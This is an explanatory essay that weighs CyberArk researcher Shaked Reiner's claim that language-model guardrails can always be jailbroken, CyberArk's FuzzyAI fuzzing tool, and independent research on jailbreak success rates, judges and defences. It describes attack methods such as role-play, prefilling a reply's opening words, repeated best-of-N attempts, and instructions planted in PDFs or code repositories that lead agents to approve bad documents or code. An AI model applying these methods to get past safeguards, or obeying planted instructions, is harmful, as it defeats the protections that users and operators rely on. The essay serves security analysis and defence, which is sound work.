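# Shaked Reiner's argument that language-model guardrails can be jailbroken

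## What did Reiner claim, and what did CyberArk claim for FuzzyAI?

Shaked Reiner is a principal cyber researcher at CyberArk Labs, the research group of the security company CyberArk. In 2024 and 2025 he argued that attackers will always be able to get past the safeguards on large language models, and that engineers should therefore build systems as if the model inside them were hostile. He previously did conventional vulnerability research. His *Golden SAML* (2017) describes how to forge the login token that many cloud applications accept, and *Fuzzing RDP* (2021), written with Or Ben-Porath, describes how to find flaws in Windows remote-desktop software by feeding it automatically varied input. Mathew (2026), of Google's security firm Mandiant, still ranked the login attack among the most effective ways to forge an identity on Microsoft systems.

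CyberArk sells identity security software, which controls what people and programs can log in to and what they can do once inside. In December 2024 the company released FuzzyAI, a free, open-source tool that tests language models for weaknesses, and announced that the tool had broken through the safeguards of every major model tested. This announcement and Reiner's argument came from the same laboratory within a few months of each other and support similar conclusions, but different people made them, and each depends on different things being true.

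### The terms

A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is a program trained on text that produces text in reply to a prompt. The word "guardrail" covers two ways to prevent unwanted replies, safety training and external filters. Suppose a bookshop puts a model on its website to recommend novels, and the owner does not want it to give away endings. With safety training, which CyberArk's researchers usually call "alignment", the developer trains the model to refuse when a customer asks how a book ends. With an external filter, the shop runs a separate program that checks each question and draft reply and blocks any that contains a spoiler.

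A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to reveal the ending anyway. A customer might pose as the novel's editor, checking a summary, and receive the whole plot. Prompt injection uses instructions planted in text the model reads. If a publisher hides a line in a customer review saying to recommend only that publisher's books, the next customer asks an innocent question and gets a corrupted answer. This is indirect prompt injection, because the instruction came from a document rather than from the user.

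CyberArk's researchers do not keep strictly to these distinctions, which matters because a broader definition of jailbreaking makes it easier for the claim that "attackers will always succeed" to be true. Reiner defines jailbreaking as manipulating a model into unintended or harmful behaviour, which covers both the planted review and the spoiler. His colleague Eran Shimony, who led the public presentation of FuzzyAI, defined it more narrowly in an interview, as getting a model to produce content that its rules forbid, but he did not keep to that definition. *Jailbreaking Every LLM With One Simple Click* (2025), which he wrote with Shai Dvash, describes an agent that approves fraudulent documents because of an instruction hidden in a PDF, and attributes this to a jailbreak.

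### Reiner's statements, August 2024 to August 2025

In *AI Treason*, published on CyberArk's blog on 2 August 2024, Reiner (2024) wrote that "attackers will always be able to jailbreak the model", but he limited the claim to "the current state of LLMs". As evidence, he cited a study from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, that reported a success rate of nearly 100% against leading models. He also pointed to the new attacks that researchers were publishing every month.

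Much of the post is about how much harm a jailbreak can do. Reiner thought the harm was small if the model can only talk, because the attacker gets an embarrassing screenshot or instructions that are already on the internet. He thought it was greater once the model can query a database, call outside services or reach other machines, because whoever steers the model can then steer those too. He cited a Black Hat Asia paper in which 31% of the targeted code bases had flaws of this kind, which let an attacker run arbitrary code on the system by writing to the model in ordinary language.

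Reiner therefore concluded that engineers should "assume breach", meaning they should design the system as if an attacker already controlled the model. He summarized this as "LLM == attacker". His first practical rule was "Never use an LLM as a security boundary". A security boundary is a barrier that someone relies on to stop an attacker.

In the August post, "always" appears alongside "in the current state of LLMs", so it most naturally means that a determined attacker could jailbreak any model then available. A single well-defended model at the time would have refuted that claim, while a better generation of models could only make it out of date.

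The opinion pieces that repeat the post make an even weaker claim. In *Exposing AI's Inherent Risks*, published on 26 September, Reiner (2024) wrote only that models "in their current form" are susceptible to jailbreaking. The word "always" now appears in the advice, which is always to treat a model as a potential security risk, and no longer in the claim about jailbreaking. Reiner's *Catching the enemy within AI*, a nearly identical article on the British site Teiss, has the same limited wording. Both articles rest on the same EPFL and Black Hat papers as the August post and add no new evidence. They do add the phrase "identity security", which is what CyberArk sells. The phrase is absent from the August post and appears four times in the September piece, where "traditional security experience" also became "traditional identity security expertise".

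*Agents Under Attack* (Reiner, 2025), posted on 9 April, turned to agents, systems where a model's output decides what the software does next, through tools it can trigger. Its case study was a chain of four agents that review a company's code, pick the problems worth fixing, rewrite the code and submit the changes. An attacker with access to one unimportant code repository plants instructions in a file there, and the agents that read the file can then approve bad code or alter a repository that the attacker could not have reached directly. Reiner no longer put a time limit on his claim, writing at the end that "Attackers will always find ways to exploit and manipulate these models". He concluded that engineers must build security around models and not within them.

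Reiner doesn't argue for the stronger version in the post either. The attacks show how planted instructions could subvert one design, but they give no reason why every later model must be vulnerable to the same thing. A few lines earlier, he called the work an initial analysis and wrote that there was no silver bullet "as of now", which is close to the old limit. So he may have wanted only a punchy ending, but what he wrote is a forecast. His advice was less absolute. He listed guardrails among the measures against every kind of attack that goes through the model, so he evidently thought them useful but insufficient.

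Later that month Reiner and his colleague Mark Cherp spoke at the RSAC security conference in San Francisco about research into what happens inside a model during a jailbreak. SC Media's *RSAC 2025* (2025) reported that the two described attack and defence as a cat-and-mouse game, and that Reiner's main advice to organisations was to "never trust your LLM". The comparison suggests an endless contest, but not one the attacker must always win. CyberArk (2025) advertised an August webinar in which Reiner and Nil Ashkenazi, a software engineering intern, would show what happens when attackers manipulate agents. By then Reiner was focusing much more on agents and what they can access than on chatbots that say things they shouldn't.

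On 10 April 2025, the day after *Agents Under Attack* appeared, CyberArk (2025) announced a software product for securing AI agents. The Hans India's *CyberArk Announces Identity Security Solution to Secure AI Agents At Scale* lists features including managing agents' credentials and enforcing least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. Reiner also recommended least privilege. By 2026 CyberArk, now owned by the larger security firm Palo Alto Networks, was presenting agents as a new class of "machine identities" belonging to customers, which its products could protect.

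Reiner's employer gains when readers accept his conclusion, so the case for it should rest on evidence from people without that stake. This doesn't make Reiner wrong. Least privilege is an old principle of computer security, and it would have been odd for him to leave it out.

### The claim about FuzzyAI

CyberArk (2024), not Reiner, made the claim about FuzzyAI. The company launched the tool on 11 December 2024, to coincide with the Black Hat Europe conference, and described it as a framework that "has jailbroken every major tested AI model". Peretz Regev, its chief product officer, repeated the claim in nearly the same words. The tool automates both known and in-house attack methods, and had more than ten at launch.

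CyberArk's release doesn't list the models or give the number of attempts or a success rate. The claim also depends heavily on the words "major" and "tested", since CyberArk decided which models to test and which of them were major. Looser wording appeared within a day in Channel Insider's *CyberArk Launches FuzzyAI to Test AI Models for Security Risks* (2024), where Regev's quotation lacks the word "major" and the reporter wrote that the tool had jailbroken every model it tested.

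The same article quotes two of the tool's developers, Shimony and Shai Dvash, who were more restrained than their employer. Shimony said the industry needs systematic testing. Dvash acknowledged that security always involves more than the model a company deploys.

Shimony qualified the slogan two months later on CyberArk's *AI Gone Rogue* (2025), a 12 February episode of the company's podcast. When the host mentioned that the team had reportedly jailbroken 20 widely used models, Shimony replied that it had jailbroken every model it tested, "at least at some point in time", but that this did not make all of them easy to exploit today. He had already told the host that jailbreaking had been extremely easy two years before and that security had since improved dramatically. Read this way, the slogan describes past successes, some of them perhaps against weaknesses that developers have since fixed.

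Shimony also gave a reason to expect more successes. He said that when Microsoft fixes a bug in Windows, that bug is fixed for good, whereas blocking one jailbreak does nothing to stop new ones from emerging. This is closer to an argument for "always" than anything in Reiner's posts, but it only describes how repairs had gone so far. A different kind of defence might or might not do better.

Shimony seems to have thought so. In late February 2025 he jailbroke Claude 3.7, then the newest model from the AI company Anthropic, faster than he had jailbroken the previous version. Channel Insider's *CyberArk Jailbreaks Claude 3.7, Shows AI Security Challenge* (2025) reported his claim that the tool could, "to this point", jailbreak every model. In the same interview he said that businesses had needed almost two decades to develop robust protection against malware, and that he hoped this kind of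 testing would make jailbreaks rarer. The comparison with malware implies that he expected slow progress, which differs from the outlook in Reiner's sentence of April 2025.

Reiner does not appear in any of this. Neither the release nor the launch coverage quotes him. Only Shimony and Dvash signed *Jailbreaking Every LLM With One Simple Click*, the main account of the tool, in which they thanked Ashkenazi, Cherp and Niv Rabin for their help. When the podcast's host asked who else had built it, Shimony did not mention Reiner. Shimony and Cherp were the speakers for *FuzzyAI*, a conference talk on the project.

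Reiner worked close to the FuzzyAI project. Cherp spoke with him at RSAC, and Ashkenazi presented with him in August. *AI Treason* also follows a remark about novel jailbreaks with a playful promise of another post. But no public statement by Reiner about FuzzyAI has come to light. The slogan about every major model is CyberArk's, and it would be wrong to cite it as his finding.

### Three claims to keep apart

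Taken together, Reiner's posts and CyberArk's publicity contain three claims:

- (A) CyberArk's researchers jailbroke every model they tested at least once.
- (B) Attackers will always be able to jailbreak large language models.
- (C) A model must therefore never serve as a security boundary.

Claim A is about the past, and one successful jailbreak per model is enough to make it true. A jailbreak that took ten thousand attempts, against a model nobody uses any more, counts as much as one that works every time. So the claim could be accurate and still be of little help to a company assessing its risk.

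Reiner made Claim B in a weaker form in August 2024 and a stronger form in April 2025. Evidence about current models can support or refute the weaker form. The stronger form also covers models that do not exist yet, so no number of past jailbreaks can prove it. Proving it would take an argument, based on how models work, that no amount of training or filtering could prevent every jailbreak. A system that withstood skilled attackers for years, despite their strong incentives to break it, would count heavily against the stronger form.

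Claim C is advice, and the "therefore" suggests that B is both necessary and sufficient to support it. Both look doubtful. If attackers can jailbreak a model today, it is a poor barrier today, even if researchers fix the problem later. And even a proof that jailbreaks will never end would not establish that a model is unfit to serve as a security boundary. Attackers keep finding flaws in operating systems and browsers, yet engineers rely on both as security boundaries. C would need some further reason to think that a model fails more often than the barriers people already accept, or in ways that are harder to foresee and repair.

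## What can a fuzzer show about a model's guardrails?

Security engineers developed fuzzing to find flaws in ordinary software. A fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs for a program and runs the program on each one to see whether it crashes. To test a photo viewer, for example, a fuzzer might take a valid image file, change a few bytes at random, open the result in the viewer, and repeat the process, perhaps millions of times. Most of the altered files cause no problems. Occasionally one makes the viewer write to memory it shouldn't and crash, which reveals a flaw that an attacker might have used.

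Random changes alone rarely get far into a complicated program, so many modern fuzzers are coverage-guided. They record which parts of the code each input runs, keep the inputs that reach new code, and base the next round of changes on those. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* that traditional fuzzers mostly edit bits and bytes without regard to what the input means. People take over once the program crashes. Google (2024) describes the last steps of its process as tracing each crash to its root cause and fixing the vulnerability.

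### How FuzzyAI works

Shimony compared FuzzyAI with this kind of testing on CyberArk's podcast, saying his team had taken the idea of a fuzzer and applied it to language models. In print, he and Dvash were more careful, writing that the tool "differs from traditional fuzzing", though they said little about how.

Shimony divides the tool into four parts:

- **Attack methods** turn a disallowed request into a prompt that might get past the guardrails.
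- **Models** are the targets, which can run on the tester's own computer or behind an online service.
- **Judges**, which he calls classifiers, decide whether a reply counts as a jailbreak.
- **Mutators** alter a prompt so that it looks less malicious. Shimony thought developers might also use them defensively, to turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

The tester supplies a request and chooses a method, a model and a judge. FuzzyAI builds a prompt, sends it to the model and passes the reply to the judge. If the model refuses, the tool can change the prompt and try again until the judge reports a success or the attempts run out.

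Most of FuzzyAI's attack methods came from outside CyberArk. The project's public documentation, CyberArk's *FuzzyAI Fuzzer* (2024), listed 18 methods by July 2025 and cited an outside source for 13, usually a research paper. The methods include emotional persuasion, role-play and conversations that escalate gradually. Of the other five, one sends the request unchanged and another only makes it more polite. FuzzyAI is therefore mostly a library of known attacks with a convenient way to run them. That is useful, but it isn't much like a program that explores unfamiliar software by itself.

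### Where the comparison with software breaks down

It is clear when a program has crashed, even if engineers disagree about whether the crash is dangerous. Whether a reply counts as a jailbreak depends on a judge, and judges differ. *Classifiers* (Dvash, 2024) lists ten judges that come with FuzzyAI. The default uses a language model to decide whether the reply is harmful. Another counts any reply that doesn't begin with an obvious refusal as a jailbreak. It would record one even if a customer asked the bookshop's model for the ending of a novel and the model only replied, "What a wonderful book! Have you read her earlier ones?"

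The choice of judge can greatly change the result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight kinds of attack on three small open models, using the same 50 requests each time. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted 144 successes out of 150, while one that checked for specific and convincing answers counted four. The researchers read the selected replies from one model and found that 31 of the 50 just translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

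In their tutorial, Shimony and Dvash tell new users that the choice of judge "is not critical". That is reasonable advice for someone about to read a single reply on the screen. They also call judges crucial for benchmarks, and a claim about every major model is much closer to a benchmark than to a check of one reply.

Software bugs are also usually easier to reproduce than jailbreaks. The file that crashed the photo viewer yesterday will usually crash it today, but models generally choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and an answer on another. Shimony gave this as a reason why jailbreak research is hard to verify. His team read hundreds of papers and found many of the results impossible to replicate. Some of the researchers he contacted admitted that they couldn't repeat their own findings, and others never replied. He named no papers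 and gave no count, but Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) had the same trouble. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, they tried to repeat a translation attack with a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 and got replies that were generally empty or incoherent.

Shimony contrasts Windows, where a patch closes a bug, with language models, where blocking one jailbreak leaves room for others. This is partly right. Windows still has other bugs after a patch, but engineers understand the repair better. Thousands of different files may crash the viewer because of the same few faulty lines of code, and correcting those lines stops all of those crashes. Nobody can usually identify the equivalent lines in a language model, so developers retrain it on examples or add a filter, then test which other attacks this stops. Sometimes it stops many. Souly and colleagues found that attacks which add computer-optimised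 text to a request worked on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, and suggested that developers may have trained the newer models against the whole method.

The comparison with software fuzzing is hardest to defend on coverage. Full code coverage doesn't prove that a program is safe, but engineers can use coverage measurements to find the parts nobody has tested. A language model runs essentially the same code for every prompt, so code coverage would be close to its maximum after the first prompt, and a tester would learn almost nothing from measuring it after that. A tester could instead count topics, attack methods or patterns of activity inside the network, but it is unclear whether a high score on any of these would mean that few jailbreaks remained.

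CyberArk's researchers seem to have hoped for an answer early on. Shimony and Cherp subtitled their conference talk "Attacking LLMs with Coverage-Guided Fuzzing". The released tool's documentation lists "mutation-based, generation-based, and intelligent fuzzing" but doesn't mention coverage, and a July 2026 copy of CyberArk's *FuzzyAI Fuzzer* page has the same list. The team may have experimented with coverage guidance privately.

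Urian, Tecliceanu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Blind Spots*, apply a different part of the idea. They describe a prototype from the security company CrowdStrike that uses feedback to guide its tests of language models. Feedback can make a search more efficient, but it doesn't measure how much remains unsearched. So when a prompt fuzzer finds nothing, the tester learns little more than that the attacks it tried failed on the requests it tested.

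### How the number of attempts changes the result

A fuzzer can make thousands of attempts with little effort, which raises the chance that at least one will succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.001 and n is 1,000, the chance of at least one jailbreak is 63%. A model that refuses 999 times out of 1,000 is therefore more likely than not to be on the list of models the fuzzer has jailbroken.

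The same formula applies to the judge's mistakes. If a model refuses every attempt but the judge wrongly flags 1% of the refusals, then, again assuming independence, the probability of at least one false "jailbreak" in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%.

| Attempts | At least one real jailbreak, if 0.1% of attempts succeed | At least one false jailbreak, if the judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals |
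|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

A tester who looks only at whether the tool reported a jailbreak can't tell the weak model from the perfect one. The tester could tell them apart by reading the flagged replies, which would take little work because 500 attempts on the perfect model would produce about five false alarms.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Variations on one prompt may all fail for the same reason, and a judge that misgrades one odd reply will probably misgrade similar ones. Requests also differ in difficulty. When a tester averages over many requests, attempts on the easy ones succeed early and attempts on the hard ones keep failing, so success rises more slowly than the formula predicts from the average p. An attacker who learns from each refusal might succeed faster than it predicts. *Depth, Not Breadth*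 (2026) recommends counting how many distinct replies the attempts produced, since a thousand attempts that all produce the same reply effectively count as one.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how repeated attempts affect jailbreak success on actual models. They sent up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each of 159 disallowed requests, stopping when a judge reported success, and then read the flagged replies themselves. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single unaltered attempt succeeded for 0.6% of the requests. The figure rose to 41% with 100 altered attempts and 78% with 10,000. These are shares of requests with at least one success, so a request that succeeded only after thousands of attempts counts the same as one that succeeded on the first.

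When the researchers resent a successful text prompt at the ordinary level of randomness, it worked between 15% and 46% of the time, depending on the model. On some models, false positives had also stopped the search early. The judge had counted replies as jailbreaks that human reviewers later rejected, so the attack seemed to have reached a limit when it hadn't. A judge's mistakes can therefore cause the search to miss real jailbreaks as well as report false ones.

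Hughes and colleagues found that success rose so regularly with the number of attempts that they could predict the success rate at 10,000 attempts from the first 1,000. They described the curve as resembling a power law, which here would mean that each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the negative logarithm of the success rate by a constant factor. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law, but nobody in this exchange disputes that more attempts bring more successes.

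Repeating a harmful request can get a model to comply even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old and small model, 100 times each without changing a word. Every request succeeded at least once according to a judge that checked for refusal phrases. The share fell to half under a stricter judge and to about 42% in the researchers' own informal reading. A fair test of a jailbreak method should therefore include sending the plain request equally often, to measure how much the method adds.

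### Did CyberArk jailbreak every model it tested?

Claim A is probably true, because it requires only one success per model, and independent researchers did much more than that to models of the same period. Hughes and colleagues jailbroke each of the eight text models in their main comparison on at least half of their requests. Souly and colleagues tried 37 methods on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. No single method averaged above 0.74 on their scale from 0 to 1, and most scored below 0.3 on GPT-4o. But when they took the best method for each request, the average was at least 0.95 on all three models. A tool with many methods has the same advantage.

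CyberArk still hasn't published the evidence needed to check its claim: a list of the models it tested, the requests, the number of attempts, the judge and the success rates. Shimony and Dvash's article demonstrates successes on a handful of models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, but gives no success rates. This is awkward because Shimony and Dvash also criticize academic researchers for withholding implementation details and lacking standard benchmarks.

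Without those records, nobody can infer from Claim A how often the attacks work or which models resist them best. The claim is also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The July 2026 copy of the project page still lists Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o among the supported models.

The claim also does not establish that the replies were useful to an attacker, which is a separate question from whether the model refused. Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT, a set of 313 disallowed requests with its own judge, to answer that question. The judge scores a refusal as zero. It rates any other answer on how specific and how convincing it is, then averages the two ratings.

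To test the judge, the researchers paid five people to rate 1,361 replies and compared the ratings with those of several automated judges. On average, searching for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on the scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT's main version was off by 0.01. OpenAI's moderation service understated success and ranked the methods no better than chance, although Dvash writes in a list of FuzzyAI's judges that it "seems to be the most effective". *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also places StrongREJECT among the strongest judges, across two datasets.

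Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbroken models gave poor answers because the attacks themselves made the answers worse. To test this, they applied the 37 methods to a model that had no safety training and so was unlikely to refuse. The methods that best overcame other models' refusals tended to make this model's answers worse. They found the same pattern when they disguised harmless exam questions with these methods and gave them to GPT-4o.

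Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the damage more exactly. It is hard to grade instructions for a weapon, so they made models refuse questions with known answers, mostly in biology and school mathematics. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. Their "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before

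They counted only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't inflate the figure. In the worst case, the tax was 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 94% of the school problems, so losing 92% of that accuracy would leave it solving about 8%.

Other methods barely reduced accuracy, and a method's success rate did not predict how much accuracy fell. The largest losses came from a method in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, while one that fills the prompt with examples of compliance largely preserved accuracy. FuzzyAI includes both methods, so a "jailbroken" result could come with a large loss of accuracy or a small one.

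This is in some tension with StrongREJECT, which ranked the rewriting method among the most effective, probably because it rewards specific and convincing answers, and a wrong answer can be both. Mathematics may also exaggerate the problem, since a small change in wording can ruin a sum but leave a request for general advice intact. When Nikolić and colleagues rewrote sums to sound sinister, to trigger Claude 3.5 Haiku's real safety training, the largest loss was 26%. Many jailbroken replies are less accurate than they look, but they may still be harmful.

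### What the failures are good for

A developer repairing a model needs much less evidence than a buyer comparing several. The developer can start from one real failure, even a rare one, and an automated tool can collect many failures and repeat the tests after every update.

The best example is a fuzzer that targets judges. These are language models that companies increasingly use as external filters, to decide whether another model's reply breaks the rules. In March 2026 Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, CyberArk's new owner, reported that its tool AdvJudge-Zero could make such filters approve violations. The research paper *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes an automated search for inputs that reverse a judge's yes-or-no decision. Fuzzing is better suited to this search than to jailbreaking, because a program can detect a reversed decision almost as easily as a crash.

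After the researchers retrained the judges on the failures they had found, the attack's success rate reportedly fell to near zero. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against this kind of problem, so independent replication would be useful. If the result holds, a repair can stop a whole family of inputs, which is more than one would expect from Shimony's comparison with Windows. The result doesn't show how the retrained judges would perform against an attacker who knew about the retraining and looked for other weaknesses.

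## Does research support the claim that attackers will always succeed?

Reiner's main evidence for Claim B, that attackers will always be able to jailbreak large language models, was the EPFL study he cited in August 2024, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) took 50 harmful requests from an existing test set and tried to get each one past the safety training of leading models. They reported success on all 50 requests for each of the 14 models in their main results, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Meta's Llama.

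The researchers used different kinds of access for different models. For the six open models, they had access to the whole network. OpenAI's interface showed how likely its two models were to choose particular words. Anthropic's interface showed only text, but for five of the six Claude models the researchers used a feature that let them write the opening words of the reply.

GPT-4 judged the replies, and only a score of 10 out of 10 counted as a jailbreak. The researchers also read the replies themselves and found a significant number of false positives on Claude 2.1, so the 100% success rate reported for that model is too high. Adapting the attack to each model, though not to each request, seems to have mattered a lot. Earlier attacks had succeeded on only 38% of requests to the largest Llama 2 model, although the set of requests was different.

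This was very good evidence for the limited claim Reiner made at the time, about "the current state of LLMs". Developers have since replaced these models, and the leading companies have put external filters around their most capable ones. Even at the time, Andriushchenko and colleagues mentioned two earlier methods that had stopped working when OpenAI changed one setting in its interface. The study gives much weaker support to Reiner's stronger claim of April 2025, which also covers future models.

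### Why safety training is brittle

The Princeton University paper *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) offers one explanation. A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far. Qi and colleagues studied Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 2 and found that safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of the reply.

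That is usually enough, because a reply that begins with an apology tends to continue as a refusal. But if a customer gets the bookshop's model to begin its reply with "Of course, the novel ends when", the model may continue much as if nobody had trained it to keep endings secret. This would explain why writing the opening words worked so well on Claude, although Qi and colleagues did not test Claude.

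Researchers proposed training models to recover after a bad start. Princeton Engineering's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* reports that this worked against a number of attacks but that tighter constraints could make a model less useful. Prateek Mittal, one of the study's leaders, called this deeper training necessary but not sufficient.

Later work suggests that the weakness can be at least partly fixed. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared staged safety training with standard safety training on three models. Between positions 20 and 100 of an unsafe reply, staged training suppressed the unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training on average. The models also became better at resisting attacks that supply the opening words of the reply.

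Reiner and Cherp instead looked for weak layers within the model. At RSAC, they described switching off the layers of open models one at a time to see which ones a refusal depended on. According to SC Media, they believed attackers could target the weak layers while defenders strengthened them. Neither explanation gives much support to the claim that attackers will always succeed, since both describe defects that better training might fix.

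### What the proofs assume

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) is the best-known attempt to prove mathematically that jailbreaks are unavoidable. It proves that, within its framework, prompts exist that can trigger any behaviour a model has some chance of showing, and that the probability of triggering it rises with the length of the prompt. Under that framework, safety training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it can't rule out jailbreaks.

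A simplified version of the reasoning goes as follows. Treat the bookshop's model as a mixture of two booksellers, a discreet one and a tactless one who gives away endings. Safety training has reduced the tactless bookseller's share of the mixture to a small number, α. Now the customer writes a prompt in which each sentence is r times as likely to appear in the tactless bookseller's conversations as in the discreet one's. Each sentence shifts the model's predictions towards the tactless bookseller, and after n sentences the odds that this bookseller writes the reply are:

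odds = α / (1 − α) × rⁿ

If α is one in a million and r is 2, the odds are about even after 20 sentences and about 1,000 to 1 after 30. If α were a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only about ten more sentences to reach the same odds.

The argument holds only if some tactless share survives training, which seems likely for today's methods. The model must also keep behaving like this mixture as the prompt grows, but a real model might learn to be more cautious when a prompt is long and strange. Finally, the attacker must be able to write a long enough prompt, and no filter can block it.

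Even if all of this holds, the proof establishes only that a suitable prompt exists. It doesn't provide an efficient way to find one, and an attack is much harder if the attacker has to search a trillion possible prompts rather than a thousand.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) extends the theory to external filters that read prompts. Its proof uses time-lock puzzles, which take a set amount of computing time to solve. An attacker hides a request in one. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and answer, but a filter much faster than the model can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

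This result assumes such puzzles exist, which cryptographers have not proved, and it shows only that at least one model would be impossible to protect this way. According to the paper, the model in its proof may behave in contrived ways. The theorem is still a good reason not to rely on a small, fast prompt filter alone, but it doesn't estimate how much time or money an attacker would need to get past a particular company's filter.

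### How published defences fared

The strongest experimental evidence against defences comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The group attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

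Some of the defences added instructions to the prompt, some retrained the model on known attacks, some used external filters, and others relied on a secret the attacker wasn't supposed to know. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against one retrained model 2% of the time, but the success rate rose to 96% when attackers could adapt their attacks. Three of the four external filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

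Nasr and colleagues repeatedly found that a defense's resistance to known attacks was a poor predictor of its resistance to new ones. This is a reason to be cautious about the judges that Palo Alto Networks retrained.

They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants, who together succeeded in every scenario. On a selected subset, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans 100%. A tool like FuzzyAI could therefore miss jailbreaks that a patient person would find.

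Most of these tests concerned prompt injection, a somewhat different problem from jailbreaking. But two of the defences mainly targeted jailbreaks, and the attacks reached success rates of 98% against one and 100% against the other.

The study is limited by its stated assumption that the attacker has a great deal of computing power. Nasr and colleagues made this assumption because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it would be to break. In some tests, the attacker also had the large advantage of seeing the filter's confidence score after each attempt. They defend this choice by comparison with cryptography, where nobody would call a code secure if a day on rented computers could break it. That standard is sensible for a proof of security, but a company that wants to deter casual misuse could reasonably accept less. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are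 useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests the safeguards of leading AI companies with their cooperation. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI's experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards, so the result was not due to a lenient judge counting useless answers as successes.

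The Institute also timed an expert jailbreaking two systems, released six months apart, for requests about biological misuse. The earlier system took 10 minutes and the later one more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. For the earlier system, the expert only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public, while the later one required a new jailbreak.

This is real progress, but two systems are too few to establish a trend. The time also measures how long it takes to discover a jailbreak, which only the first attacker has to do. If somebody publishes the jailbreak that took seven hours, the next person may need ten minutes to use it, at least until the developer blocks it. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than an expert to develop such an attack, but a novice who can copy one doesn't need to develop it.

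Protection also varies greatly within a single model. Xander Davies, who leads the Institute's red team (people who simulate attackers), said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful topics. Open models are even harder to defend, because anyone who downloads one can turn off its filters and cheaply train it not to refuse.

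The problem also doesn't seem to be disappearing as models become more capable. When the Institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation. Resistance depended mainly on how much effort the developer had put into safeguards.

The results from 2026 are similar. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that Davies's team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6, the Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. These jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI blocked those attacks, but the Institute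 expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

Expert hours may soon be a poor measure of how hard it is to jailbreak a model. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers acquire tools like this, the difficulty will depend more on computing power and on how many attempts they can make before someone stops them.

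OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, appears to be considerably harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own jailbreak tests on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, before counting the external filters. But a persistent attacker can try again. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in a passage largely about prompt injection, reports that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts.

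### Anthropic's filters

The best evidence against the stronger claim comes from Anthropic, which built external filters for the narrow purpose of blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company writes a list of what is allowed and what is forbidden, uses a model to generate many examples of each, and trains the filters on them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests in which outsiders tried to get past the filters.

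In the first, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to jailbreak a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. However, the prototype cost too much to run, and it refused so many harmless requests that its resistance to jailbreaks was not much of an achievement.

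Anthropic then built a more practical version, which used 23.7% more computation and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, the success rate fell from 86% without the filters to 4.4% with them. In February 2025 the company opened a public demonstration, in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. The system held for five days. Four participants then got the model to answer all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

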